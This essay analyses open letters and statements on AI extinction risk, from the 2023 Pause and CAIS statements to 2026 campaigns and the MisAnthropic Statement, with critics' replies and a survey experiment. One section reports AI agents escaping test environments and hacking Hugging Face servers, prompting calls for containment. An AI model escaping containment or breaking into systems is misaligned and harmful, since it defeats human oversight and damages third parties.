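Some advocates add that a warning is less believable without a request. A scientist who tells the public that AI may kill everyone but asks for nothing in particular can sound as if she doesn't quite mean it.

In March 2023, the Pause letter described the laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could reliably control, and it objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The letter agreed and turned this into a demand by saying that the point was now.

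Mowshowitz gives the best reason to doubt that this was wise. He thought the Pause letter deeply flawed and declined to sign it, but at the time he was glad it existed. He now calls that a mistake. He thinks the letter weakened the CAIS statement that followed, and that opponents have for years used it to attack anyone who worries about advanced AI, claiming that all such people must have wanted a pause. So a demand can harm people who never made it. Mowshowitz doesn't try to measure the damage, and opponents might well have found other grounds for attack without the letter.

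### A prohibition with two conditions

FLI took a different approach in the Superintelligence Statement, which makes one demand instead of setting out a programme. Hardin's press release gives a reason for each of the demand's two conditions. Bengio argued that scientists must first work out how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, and that the public needs a much stronger say in the decision. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained that nobody developing such systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable. FLI also wanted to distinguish superintelligence from useful AI, so it praised controllable tools for health, energy and education in the release.

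The other support came from a U.S. poll that FLI released at the same time. In the poll, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. These figures don't support the conclusion of Max Tegmark, FLI's president, that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", because that 95 per cent would include anyone who was unsure or wanted a few light rules.

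A law against superintelligence would need a regulator, penalties, a way to find offenders and a definition precise enough for a court. FLI's sentence has none of these. Its signers describe when the ban could end and leave the rest to others. The prohibition could be lifted only if scientists broadly agreed that a design was safe and the public also supported building it. The signers don't have to specify what share of scientists makes a "broad" consensus, or in which countries the public must approve.

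This openness lets people with opposite expectations sign the same statement. Someone who thinks researchers will solve the safety problem in five years can support a short delay, while someone who thinks they never will can support a permanent ban.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fill in what FLI left out. Their draft treaty shows how many rules and controls a prohibition might need. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The researchers estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so a new model trained on that scale would use four times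 the limit. The treaty would also ban keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Some research on algorithms would become illegal, and the halt might last for decades.

Mowshowitz signed the Superintelligence Statement on a much milder reading, in which it rules out only actions with a substantial chance of bringing about superintelligence. He argued that if the statement's loudest critics are right that superintelligence is more than a few years away, any reasonable version would hardly affect AI development before then. Both readings fit the text, and a government that adopted either could claim the signers' support.

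The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to this gap. According to Mowshowitz, Ball thought that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping everyone would take a global body with almost unchecked power. Ball also objected to the first condition. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if the signers had opposed ever building superintelligence, but he couldn't see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball would have objected to a flat prohibition too, and he may be right, but adding a qualification doesn't always win people over.

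Tegmark argued in response to Ball that campaigners were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to enforce. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements more generally, arguing that people can first establish that they care about something and then work out plans.

Alexander's defence would apply equally well to the CAIS statement. Like CAIS, FLI wrote in its preamble that one purpose was to create common knowledge, in this case of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The demand in FLI's Superintelligence Statement still adds something, because it excludes people who could sign the CAIS statement in good faith, such as someone who wants superintelligence built carefully but as soon as possible. In that sense, its signers have committed themselves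 to an outcome, though not to a way of achieving it.

### Pacing the Frontier, clause by clause

Pacing the Frontier, the employees' statement, sought a middle course, and two sympathetic readers disagreed about whether it succeeded. Mowshowitz placed it on the "Pareto frontier" between saying more and gaining more signers, meaning that it could not have said more without losing signers or gained signers without saying less. Nate Soares of MIRI, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduced and answered, found it decent by 2024 standards but thought it played down the danger. Soares had supported the Superintelligence Statement, although he would have worded that differently too.

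The text opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this outcome is "not guaranteed". Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2 and 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately, and the engineers would look bad if their joint statement began with the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz also thought this the softest sentence in the text. It let enthusiasts sign, such as an OpenAI employee, posting as viemccoy, who opposed any permanent stop and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures". But readers never learn what the bad outcome is, and "not guaranteed" would be just as true if the only danger were that AI might be a commercial disappointment.

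The employees who signed then become more definite. They report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that AI systems will then become too capable for anyone to understand or control. Soares called this part "Solid!" The employees explain how extinction might come about, which the CAIS signers did not, but they don't name extinction as the outcome.

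Soares most disliked the next sentence, which begins with realising AI's potential. He thought this made a dangerous technology sound like a good thing that needed a little extra care. Mowshowitz found this criticism too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside". The words that follow, "may need the option to buy time", are extremely cautious, since a signer grants only that society might one day want to be able to slow down. Soares called "may need" weaselly, but accepted it as the usual compromise for collecting signatures and welcomed the admission that society might have to buy time.

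A cautious premise is enough to support what the employees wanted. Even if there were only one chance in ten that the world would need to slow AI development, it could still be sensible to build the means now, because nobody could build them in a hurry. The drawback is that the text expresses the least that any signer believes. Ball, who had joined OpenAI and signed this time, wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, so "may" was accurate for him. The word greatly understated the view of his colleague Leo Gao, who wrote that the world was in a deadly race and must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought that people might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. An official who reads only the common text can't tell how many signers agree with Gao.

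The employees wanted time to "address emerging risks", a phrase Soares thought lacked candour. He suspected that outsiders would take it to mean current trouble, such as models that break out of test environments, while many signers meant machines that multiply and displace humanity. Mowshowitz conceded that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought that was the right choice. The ambiguity let a security engineer and a person who fears extinction sign the same sentence. But it may also mislead readers about what the signers fear, which is a separate problem from disagreement among the signers. If Soares is right, a government could tighten the rules on test environments and believe that it had dealt with the signers' main worry.

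Soares was equally unimpressed by "security measures" and "oversight", which he considered futile once AI systems are improving themselves in earnest. Mowshowitz replied that they help a little and that nobody had claimed they were sufficient. Soares proposed that the signers should have said that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with that version but thought many of the signers would not have signed a statement containing the word "stop".

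Neither of them said much about the sentence on competition, in which the employees explain that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure is a good reason to write to a government, but it also gives the signers' employers an excuse to do nothing until a government acts. Someone who wants a demand might reasonably ask why the employees didn't also request something from the companies.

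The drafters begin their request by mentioning work already under way to monitor the release of new models. Soares took this as an attempt to pretend that matters were under control. Mowshowitz thought the drafters were trying to appeal to the White House by presenting the request as a continuation of existing policy, which seems the more natural explanation in a letter to the U.S. government. The drafters then ask the government to support an international effort to build tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Support" could mean anything from a treaty negotiation to a small grant.

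Soares counted "pace" as another weasel word, while Mowshowitz admired it for avoiding the history of "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown". A person can pace a run by speeding up, so the word doesn't commit a signer to slower development. Deseret News still reported the request as a call to slow down. Tim Fist, a commentator Mowshowitz cites, noted that the letter did not describe a particular intervention or contain evidence strong enough to convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz thought that including either would have been a serious mistake.

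His claim that the drafters could not have said more is plausible but untested. One signer, Robert O'Callahan, said he had "a very simple reason" for signing, that he agreed with the statement (O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*), but that doesn't tell us whether he would have refused a stronger text. To find out how many signers the word "stop" would have lost, the organisers would have had to show Soares's sentence to some employees and the published one to others. Even a large loss might have been acceptable if the best-known employees had still signed.

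### Demands in the autumn of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that provides tools for building AI. Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported autonomous hacking incidents of their own. Scientists responded to these events in October 2026 with a letter that made three recommendations. The news agency dpa-AFX quoted all three and counted 463 signers from 34 countries.

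The first demand is for organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models to adopt "high-assurance containment systems" immediately, and initially to air gap those models, cutting them off from every outside network. The second is for the proposed international body to standardise safer methods of giving models some outside access. The third is for organisations to be required to report containment failures, so that others can learn from them and hold the organisations to account.

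This text meets most of the objections to a bare statement of concern. The scientists name the organisations that should act and the first thing they should do, and an outsider could in principle check whether a given model was connected to the internet. As in the Superintelligence Statement, a restriction applies until a condition is met, but here the condition is a technical standard, and the scientists propose who should write it. Some of the wording is still vague. "Initially" has no end date, and a company could dispute which of its models count as cyber-capable.

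The incidents probably made it easier to be this precise. When a model has escaped from a badly isolated environment, better isolation is an obvious remedy. No event has yet made a remedy for the dangers of superintelligence as obvious.

A second campaign, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, asks the public to sign a two-sentence statement that says AI is moving faster than our ability to control it and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign's leaders are video makers such as Mark Rober, who has 83 million YouTube subscribers, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, which has almost 26 million. They claim a combined following of more than 300 million, but this counts anyone who follows several of them more than once and is not the number of people who have signed.

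Team Human's organisers say they are making a demand because governments won't act until they see how much the public cares. In the accompanying plan, they want governments to track advanced chips, the United States and China to agree to slow down together, and a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance. The statement itself includes none of these measures and doesn't specify how much slower development should be or for how long. The first signers' reasons differ widely. One is worried about the July attack, another about misinformation, and a third about the environment and people's capacity for critical thinking.

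The Center for AI Safety, which kept demands out of its 2023 statement, has promised to deliver these signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn of 2026. Signers give a postal code so that their representative can receive their names. The centre's role is consistent with the view of the short statement's defenders, that shared concern comes first and measures follow, and also with what critics always held, that concern alone would not be enough.

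### The deadline for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the easiest of these demands to check, because its signers gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on red lines. But under the organisers' own timetable, governments would only have been starting to negotiate by then, even if every step had gone to plan. On the campaign's site, the organisers said they hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February, and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce a list of clear and verifiable ones. By December, they hoped, either someone would have started a resolution in the UN General Assembly inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would have begun talks on a treaty.

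By July 2026 the organisers reported that they had held six workshops in five countries and been in contact with diplomats from more than twenty. They found the same six areas of risk came up independently at each workshop, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and the safety of children. This suggests some agreement about where red lines should go, at least among people who attend such workshops, but it falls well short of agreement about what to prohibit.

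Officials took up parts of the idea in the following months. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, pressed for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, though France did not join them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 9 November, France published its own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

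Seven companies signed the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised to disclose known risks and to provide ways of interrupting their models, but the French announcement had no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). One of the red lines campaign's examples is a ban on systems that nobody can shut down at once if people lose control of them. The companies have promised something close to this, but their promise does not prohibit such systems. The French Center for AI Safety, which helps to run the campaign, complained that the Paris Call lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

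Progress was slower on autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's examples. At a UN conference in Geneva, seven countries proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, but on 21 November the conference agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. Tegmark complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states were content to talk "for the 14th year".

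Two days later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a summit in Barbados that the world needed an international framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He repeated this to the Security Council on 24 November and spoke of common baselines for advanced systems as something that countries had yet to agree on, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he wanted the framework within a year, which meant by late 2027.

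The campaign's main demand will almost certainly not be met by its deadline. Its advocates can still claim one benefit, because everyone can see that governments have not done what the signers asked. A statement that only calls AI risk a priority gives governments no deadline to miss. But the organisers didn't specify what the red lines should be, so they can't accuse any particular government of refusing a particular one.

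### Who signed the demands

The heads of the leading AI companies have mostly not signed statements that contain demands. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the CAIS statement but not the Pause letter. For the Superintelligence Statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names only Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang as examples of AI company executives who signed, alongside unnamed researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. If the head of one of those four companies had signed, FLI would surely have advertised it. Amodei did sign Pacing the Frontier, and Willison (2026) lists Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Safe Superintelligence, as another signatory, but that text contains no demands on their companies.

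The red lines campaign is a partial exception to the pattern. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba signed the call for an enforceable international agreement, as did Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai joined as an organisation. They may have found it easier to sign because the organisers endorsed no specific red line, whereas the Superintelligence Statement would forbid what several of these companies are openly trying to build. If so, the demands that deter company leaders are those that would soon require their own firms to give something up.

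FLI's demand also attracted people whom the CAIS statement had not been designed to reach. The Center for AI Safety's own *AI Safety Newsletter* called the signers of the Superintelligence Statement the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. FLI found a similar mix of endorsers for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including a teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Counting the signers a demand would lose assumes a fixed group of people, so it can mislead an organiser who is free to recruit others.

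None of this shows that the demand itself kept company heads from signing. Those whose names are missing may have refused, never replied, or never been asked. The texts also had different rules about who could sign, and they came out over more than three years, during which the technology changed a great deal.

Ball's case avoids some of these problems, because he opposed one text and signed another. In October 2025 he attacked the Superintelligence Statement, and nine months later he was proud to have signed Pacing the Frontier. He said that people need a plan for slowing AI development in case it becomes necessary, and that failing to make one would be negligent. The milder request may have persuaded him, but so may the attack on Hugging Face, which had become public days before he signed.

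## The case that such statements mislead or serve their signers

Some critics would object to a public warning about extinction whatever its wording. They think the subject draws attention from more pressing ones, that the people who raise it profit from doing so, or that a list of eminent names persuades readers of a claim nobody has shown to be true. These objections often appear in the same article, but each needs different evidence, and a reader can accept one without the others.

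### Present harms and the competition for attention

The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and the AI researcher Arvind Narayanan published a rebuttal, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), on the day CAIS released its statement. They granted that recent progress might have raised the chance of an AI system wiping out humanity. But they thought a global priority had to be urgent as well as important, and they doubted that preventing extinction from AI was urgent. They wrote that the world was still in a pandemic, that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that catastrophic climate change, which the CAIS sentence leaves out, had very likely begun.

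Lazar and colleagues then argued that company heads who believe present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Researchers who believe it, they said, should call for eliminating these systems instead of trying to make them safe. But they suspected that most signers expected runaway AI only after some scientific advance that nobody could predict. In that case, they argued, the harms AI already does should come first. They also asked why anyone would trust a society to handle future AI if it wouldn't do the hard work on the AI it has.

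The dilemma leaves out a middle position. Someone who expects dangerous systems in ten years and thinks governments need most of that time to prepare has a reason to call for action now, but not to switch off today's data centres. Evan Hubinger, who leads scientific work at Anthropic, holds roughly this view. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent but thought the risk from present models was low, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

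Lazar and colleagues also worried that the phrase "risk from AI" suggested a machine acting on its own. They thought a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage much sooner. They wanted the discussion to move from what to fear to what to do, including whether a democratic majority anywhere wants superhuman systems built at all. More than two years later, FLI made public support a condition for lifting the prohibition in its Superintelligence Statement, so these critics and one group of campaigners against extinction came to ask a similar question.

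Others are more concerned about who loses out when extinction gets the attention. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that research resources are limited and more urgent harms should come first. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of catastrophe. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that people were again discussing threats to humanity's survival while giving less priority to dangers such as military AI that already helps to kill people, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's safety policies have always focused on possible catastrophes at the expense of ordinary harms,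 such as chatbot errors.

Hendrycks replies that societies can manage several risks at once. In his press release for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), he wanted governments and companies to confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with misinformation and malicious use. A week later, CAIS acted on this by endorsing liability rules that researchers on present harms had proposed. But the critics worry that societies won't address all these risks in practice. A legislative committee that devotes its only hearing to extinction can't use it to examine biased hiring software, though the hearing might lead to a liability law that covers both.

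### What happens when people read about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one version of the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses beforehand. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

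One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that described AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated the risks. In February, the researchers asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given harm. They later realised that people might be mixing up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. In May, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June, they asked all three questions.

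If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read the existential headlines should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the effect of those headlines in points on each scale. The last column shows how often chance would produce an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

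| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
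| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

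The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also went up, though mostly by amounts that could easily be chance. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in May, as the critics would predict, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in June, and that result deserves more weight because the researchers had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement about a kind of risk instead of just one. Together the studies are evidence against a large distraction effect on people's opinions, but they don't rule out a small one.

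Participants in June also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The public may be hard to distract from present harms because it already takes them more seriously.

Opinion ratings are a weak test of the worry Shoker and Brookings raise, though. A participant can give both risks ten out of ten, but newspapers have limited space and research funders have limited budgets. In their first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which force people to choose, but their published test of distraction uses the separate ratings. They didn't study legislators, editors or funders. Their control group had also lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiments measure the effect of five more headlines, not of the whole debate. Hoes qualified the finding, telling the University of Zurich that discussion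 of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The evidence about legislators is only anecdotal. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that members of the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that these fears must not distract policymakers. The members listed cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation as near-term risks, and accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. They had clearly heard about extinction risk and stayed focused on other risks, but they seem to have feared that other policymakers would be distracted.

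### What company heads stand to gain

Lazar and colleagues also distrusted the executives who signed the CAIS statement. They thought that people who control a technology have usually been more dangerous than the technology itself, and that these executives were ideally placed to gather wealth and power from AI. They compared them to a Prometheus who sells people fire and then expects to run the fire brigade. They also thought the rules these executives had proposed would strengthen their position further. The CAIS statement contains no rules, so this criticism applies to what signers asked for elsewhere. Altman, for example, supported licences for makers of advanced models, and a large company can absorb the cost of a licence more easily than a start-up can.

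InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* quotes the futurist Daniel Jeffries, who called AI risk a "status game" in which people sign because it "looks good" and "costs nothing". That explanation applies to professors as much as to executives. A writer in The Wire Science suspected that AI's builders prefer to talk about a hypothetical threat because it requires far less sacrifice than dealing with the harm their products already cause.

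An executive can be right about the danger even if their motives are selfish. Evidence about what signers believe also doesn't settle whether their warnings have helped their companies, because even a sincere executive can help to drive smaller firms out of business.

Some of the best evidence on motive comes from people who have fallen out with the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". TheWrap reported that he also said the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives expressed more of it in private and toned it down for the press. He was attacking his former employers, so he had little reason to protect their reputation for sincerity. Samuel Marks, who still works at Anthropic, agreed that senior people tend to be more worried. He wrote that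 developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The technology journalist Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also cited the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but thought this made matters worse, arguing that if people who fear the technology are willing to build it, everyone else will feel free to build it too.

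Mowshowitz points out in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their own staff from talking about extinction, which would be odd if the warnings were marketing. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company might want its chief executive to give a carefully worded warning without wanting engineers to improvise. Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private is harder to explain as marketing.

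The evidence of effect is much weaker. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the companies were "creating a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and chip makers. He was describing where he thought the industry was heading, and the article has no figures on rivals losing money or customers. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the U.S. government's centre for testing AI models, made a more concrete criticism. He said the companies were promising to choose their own evaluators and set the terms of the audits, and had not asked for more oversight from that centre.

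Anthropic replied to the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, while OpenAI mentioned its recent pause in training. Amodei had answered Sacks more directly in October 2025, saying that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of start-ups and that harming them would make no sense, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*. That answer is more reassuring for start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models than for those that want to train competing ones.

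None of these critics demonstrates regulatory capture. To do so, a critic would have to identify a rule, show that the warnings helped bring it about, and show that it hurt smaller developers more than large ones.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published a short text called the MisAnthropic Statement. In it, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics accused Amodei's company of recklessness, according to The National. Three years earlier, CAIS had welcomed his signature on its statement about AI risk.

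Their main charge concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signers wrote that Anthropic warns this "could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to build it first" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). They also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its own commitments and lobbying for rules that suit it. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

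The charge about self-improvement is the easiest to check. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its AI model, Claude, helps build the next and gives the company a possible competitive advantage, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company therefore told investors about both the danger and the profit it hoped to make from approaching it.

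The charge about commitments refers to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to stop development unilaterally if it lacked certain safeguards. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the company said that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections might set the pace.

Anthropic's record on legislation is more mixed than the signers suggest. CAIS accused it of resisting several bills, including California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. The next year it publicly supported SB 53, a California law on openness about safety practices. According to Exame, CAIS thinks Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

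A draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 strengthened the critics' case, because it would have overridden some state AI laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that any override should be narrow and come with a stronger national standard. He promised to revise the wording. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, didn't think the draft came close to a very strong standard.

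The signers include Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who want to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz, who want AI development to go faster. They agree that Anthropic's warnings don't match its conduct, but probably not on which of the two should change. Tegmark complained to The National that Anthropic's leaders talk of extinction within a decade while they are "pedal to the metal" in private, and he plainly wants them to act on the warning. Someone who wants faster progress could be just as satisfied if Anthropic dropped the warning. The list of signers is therefore not evidence that the danger is real, or that Anthropic invented it.

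Several signers have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and Mary Rasenberger represents the Authors Guild, which is in dispute with AI companies over the use of books. These interests don't make their accusations false, just as Amodei's shares don't make his warnings false. The researcher Nathan Lambert, another critic of Anthropic, found the text too strong. Hendrycks said that some organisations agreed in private but would not sign for fear of losing funding or damaging relationships, much as he had described the worried executives of 2023. CAIS had again organised a text with no concrete request, this time to investors. The shares opened at $111.50, well above the offer price of $83, so the signers don't appear to have deterred many buyers.

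Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. On the first day of trading, Amodei did not address the statement but promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He also compared AI's progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200, and said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90. That would still be 50% faster than before. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports a finding by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that suggests an even larger increase, with Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

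Amodei had given a fuller answer to this kind of charge in September. He wrote that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless, so Anthropic had looked for "a middle way". In a reply to another critic, Nathan Calvin, he listed decisions that had lost the company money or influence, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that the company had suffered these losses, though he thought other considerations had sometimes forced its decisions.

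Decisions that lose a company money are better evidence of its sincerity than any signature, because a company that cared only about profit would avoid them. But they don't show that the middle way is safe. A company can believe AI is dangerous and still race to build it because it thinks someone worse would otherwise get there first, and each of its competitors can think the same. The share sale has also made restraint more expensive. Each of Anthropic's seven founders now holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price would react to safety decisions that hurt the business.

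### Names in place of reasons

The remaining complaint is that the CAIS sentence gives no reason to believe that AI could cause extinction, so a reader has only the names to go on. This would be a problem even if every signer were disinterested and present harms lost no attention. The names did not persuade Andrew Ng, who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. A week after the statement, he wrote in his letter *Existential Risk?* that he really respected some of the AI scientists who had signed but could see no realistic path from AI to extinction.

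LeCun thinks that people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as arguing that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will come to mediate all the information people receive. These views would be enough to keep him from signing a sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war, especially if he expects rules against extinction to put AI in fewer hands, but they would not have kept him from signing FLI's research letter in 2015.

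Neither a signature nor its absence is an argument for or against a statement. The Decoder's *Existential risk* reports that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, was also absent from the CAIS list at first, though he had just urged the U.S. Senate to regulate AI more.

Narayanan, who helped write the 2023 rebuttal, later set out a much fuller alternative with Sayash Kapoor. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. It separates inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from getting people and organisations to change how they work, which is much slower. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign the whole building around it. In August 2024, 40 per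 cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

They are also sceptical of impressive test results. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but little of a lawyer's work resembles that exam. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

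This matters for the CAIS list because many of its signers are experts in AI methods. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the danger depends heavily on how hospitals, armies and companies use AI, and someone who builds models has no special knowledge of that. Narayanan and Kapoor also offer predictions that could be used to check whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, which the CAIS signers do not. But their essay doesn't prove that extinction is impossible. They present the essay as a worldview, admit uncertainty and put no probabilities on their predictions.

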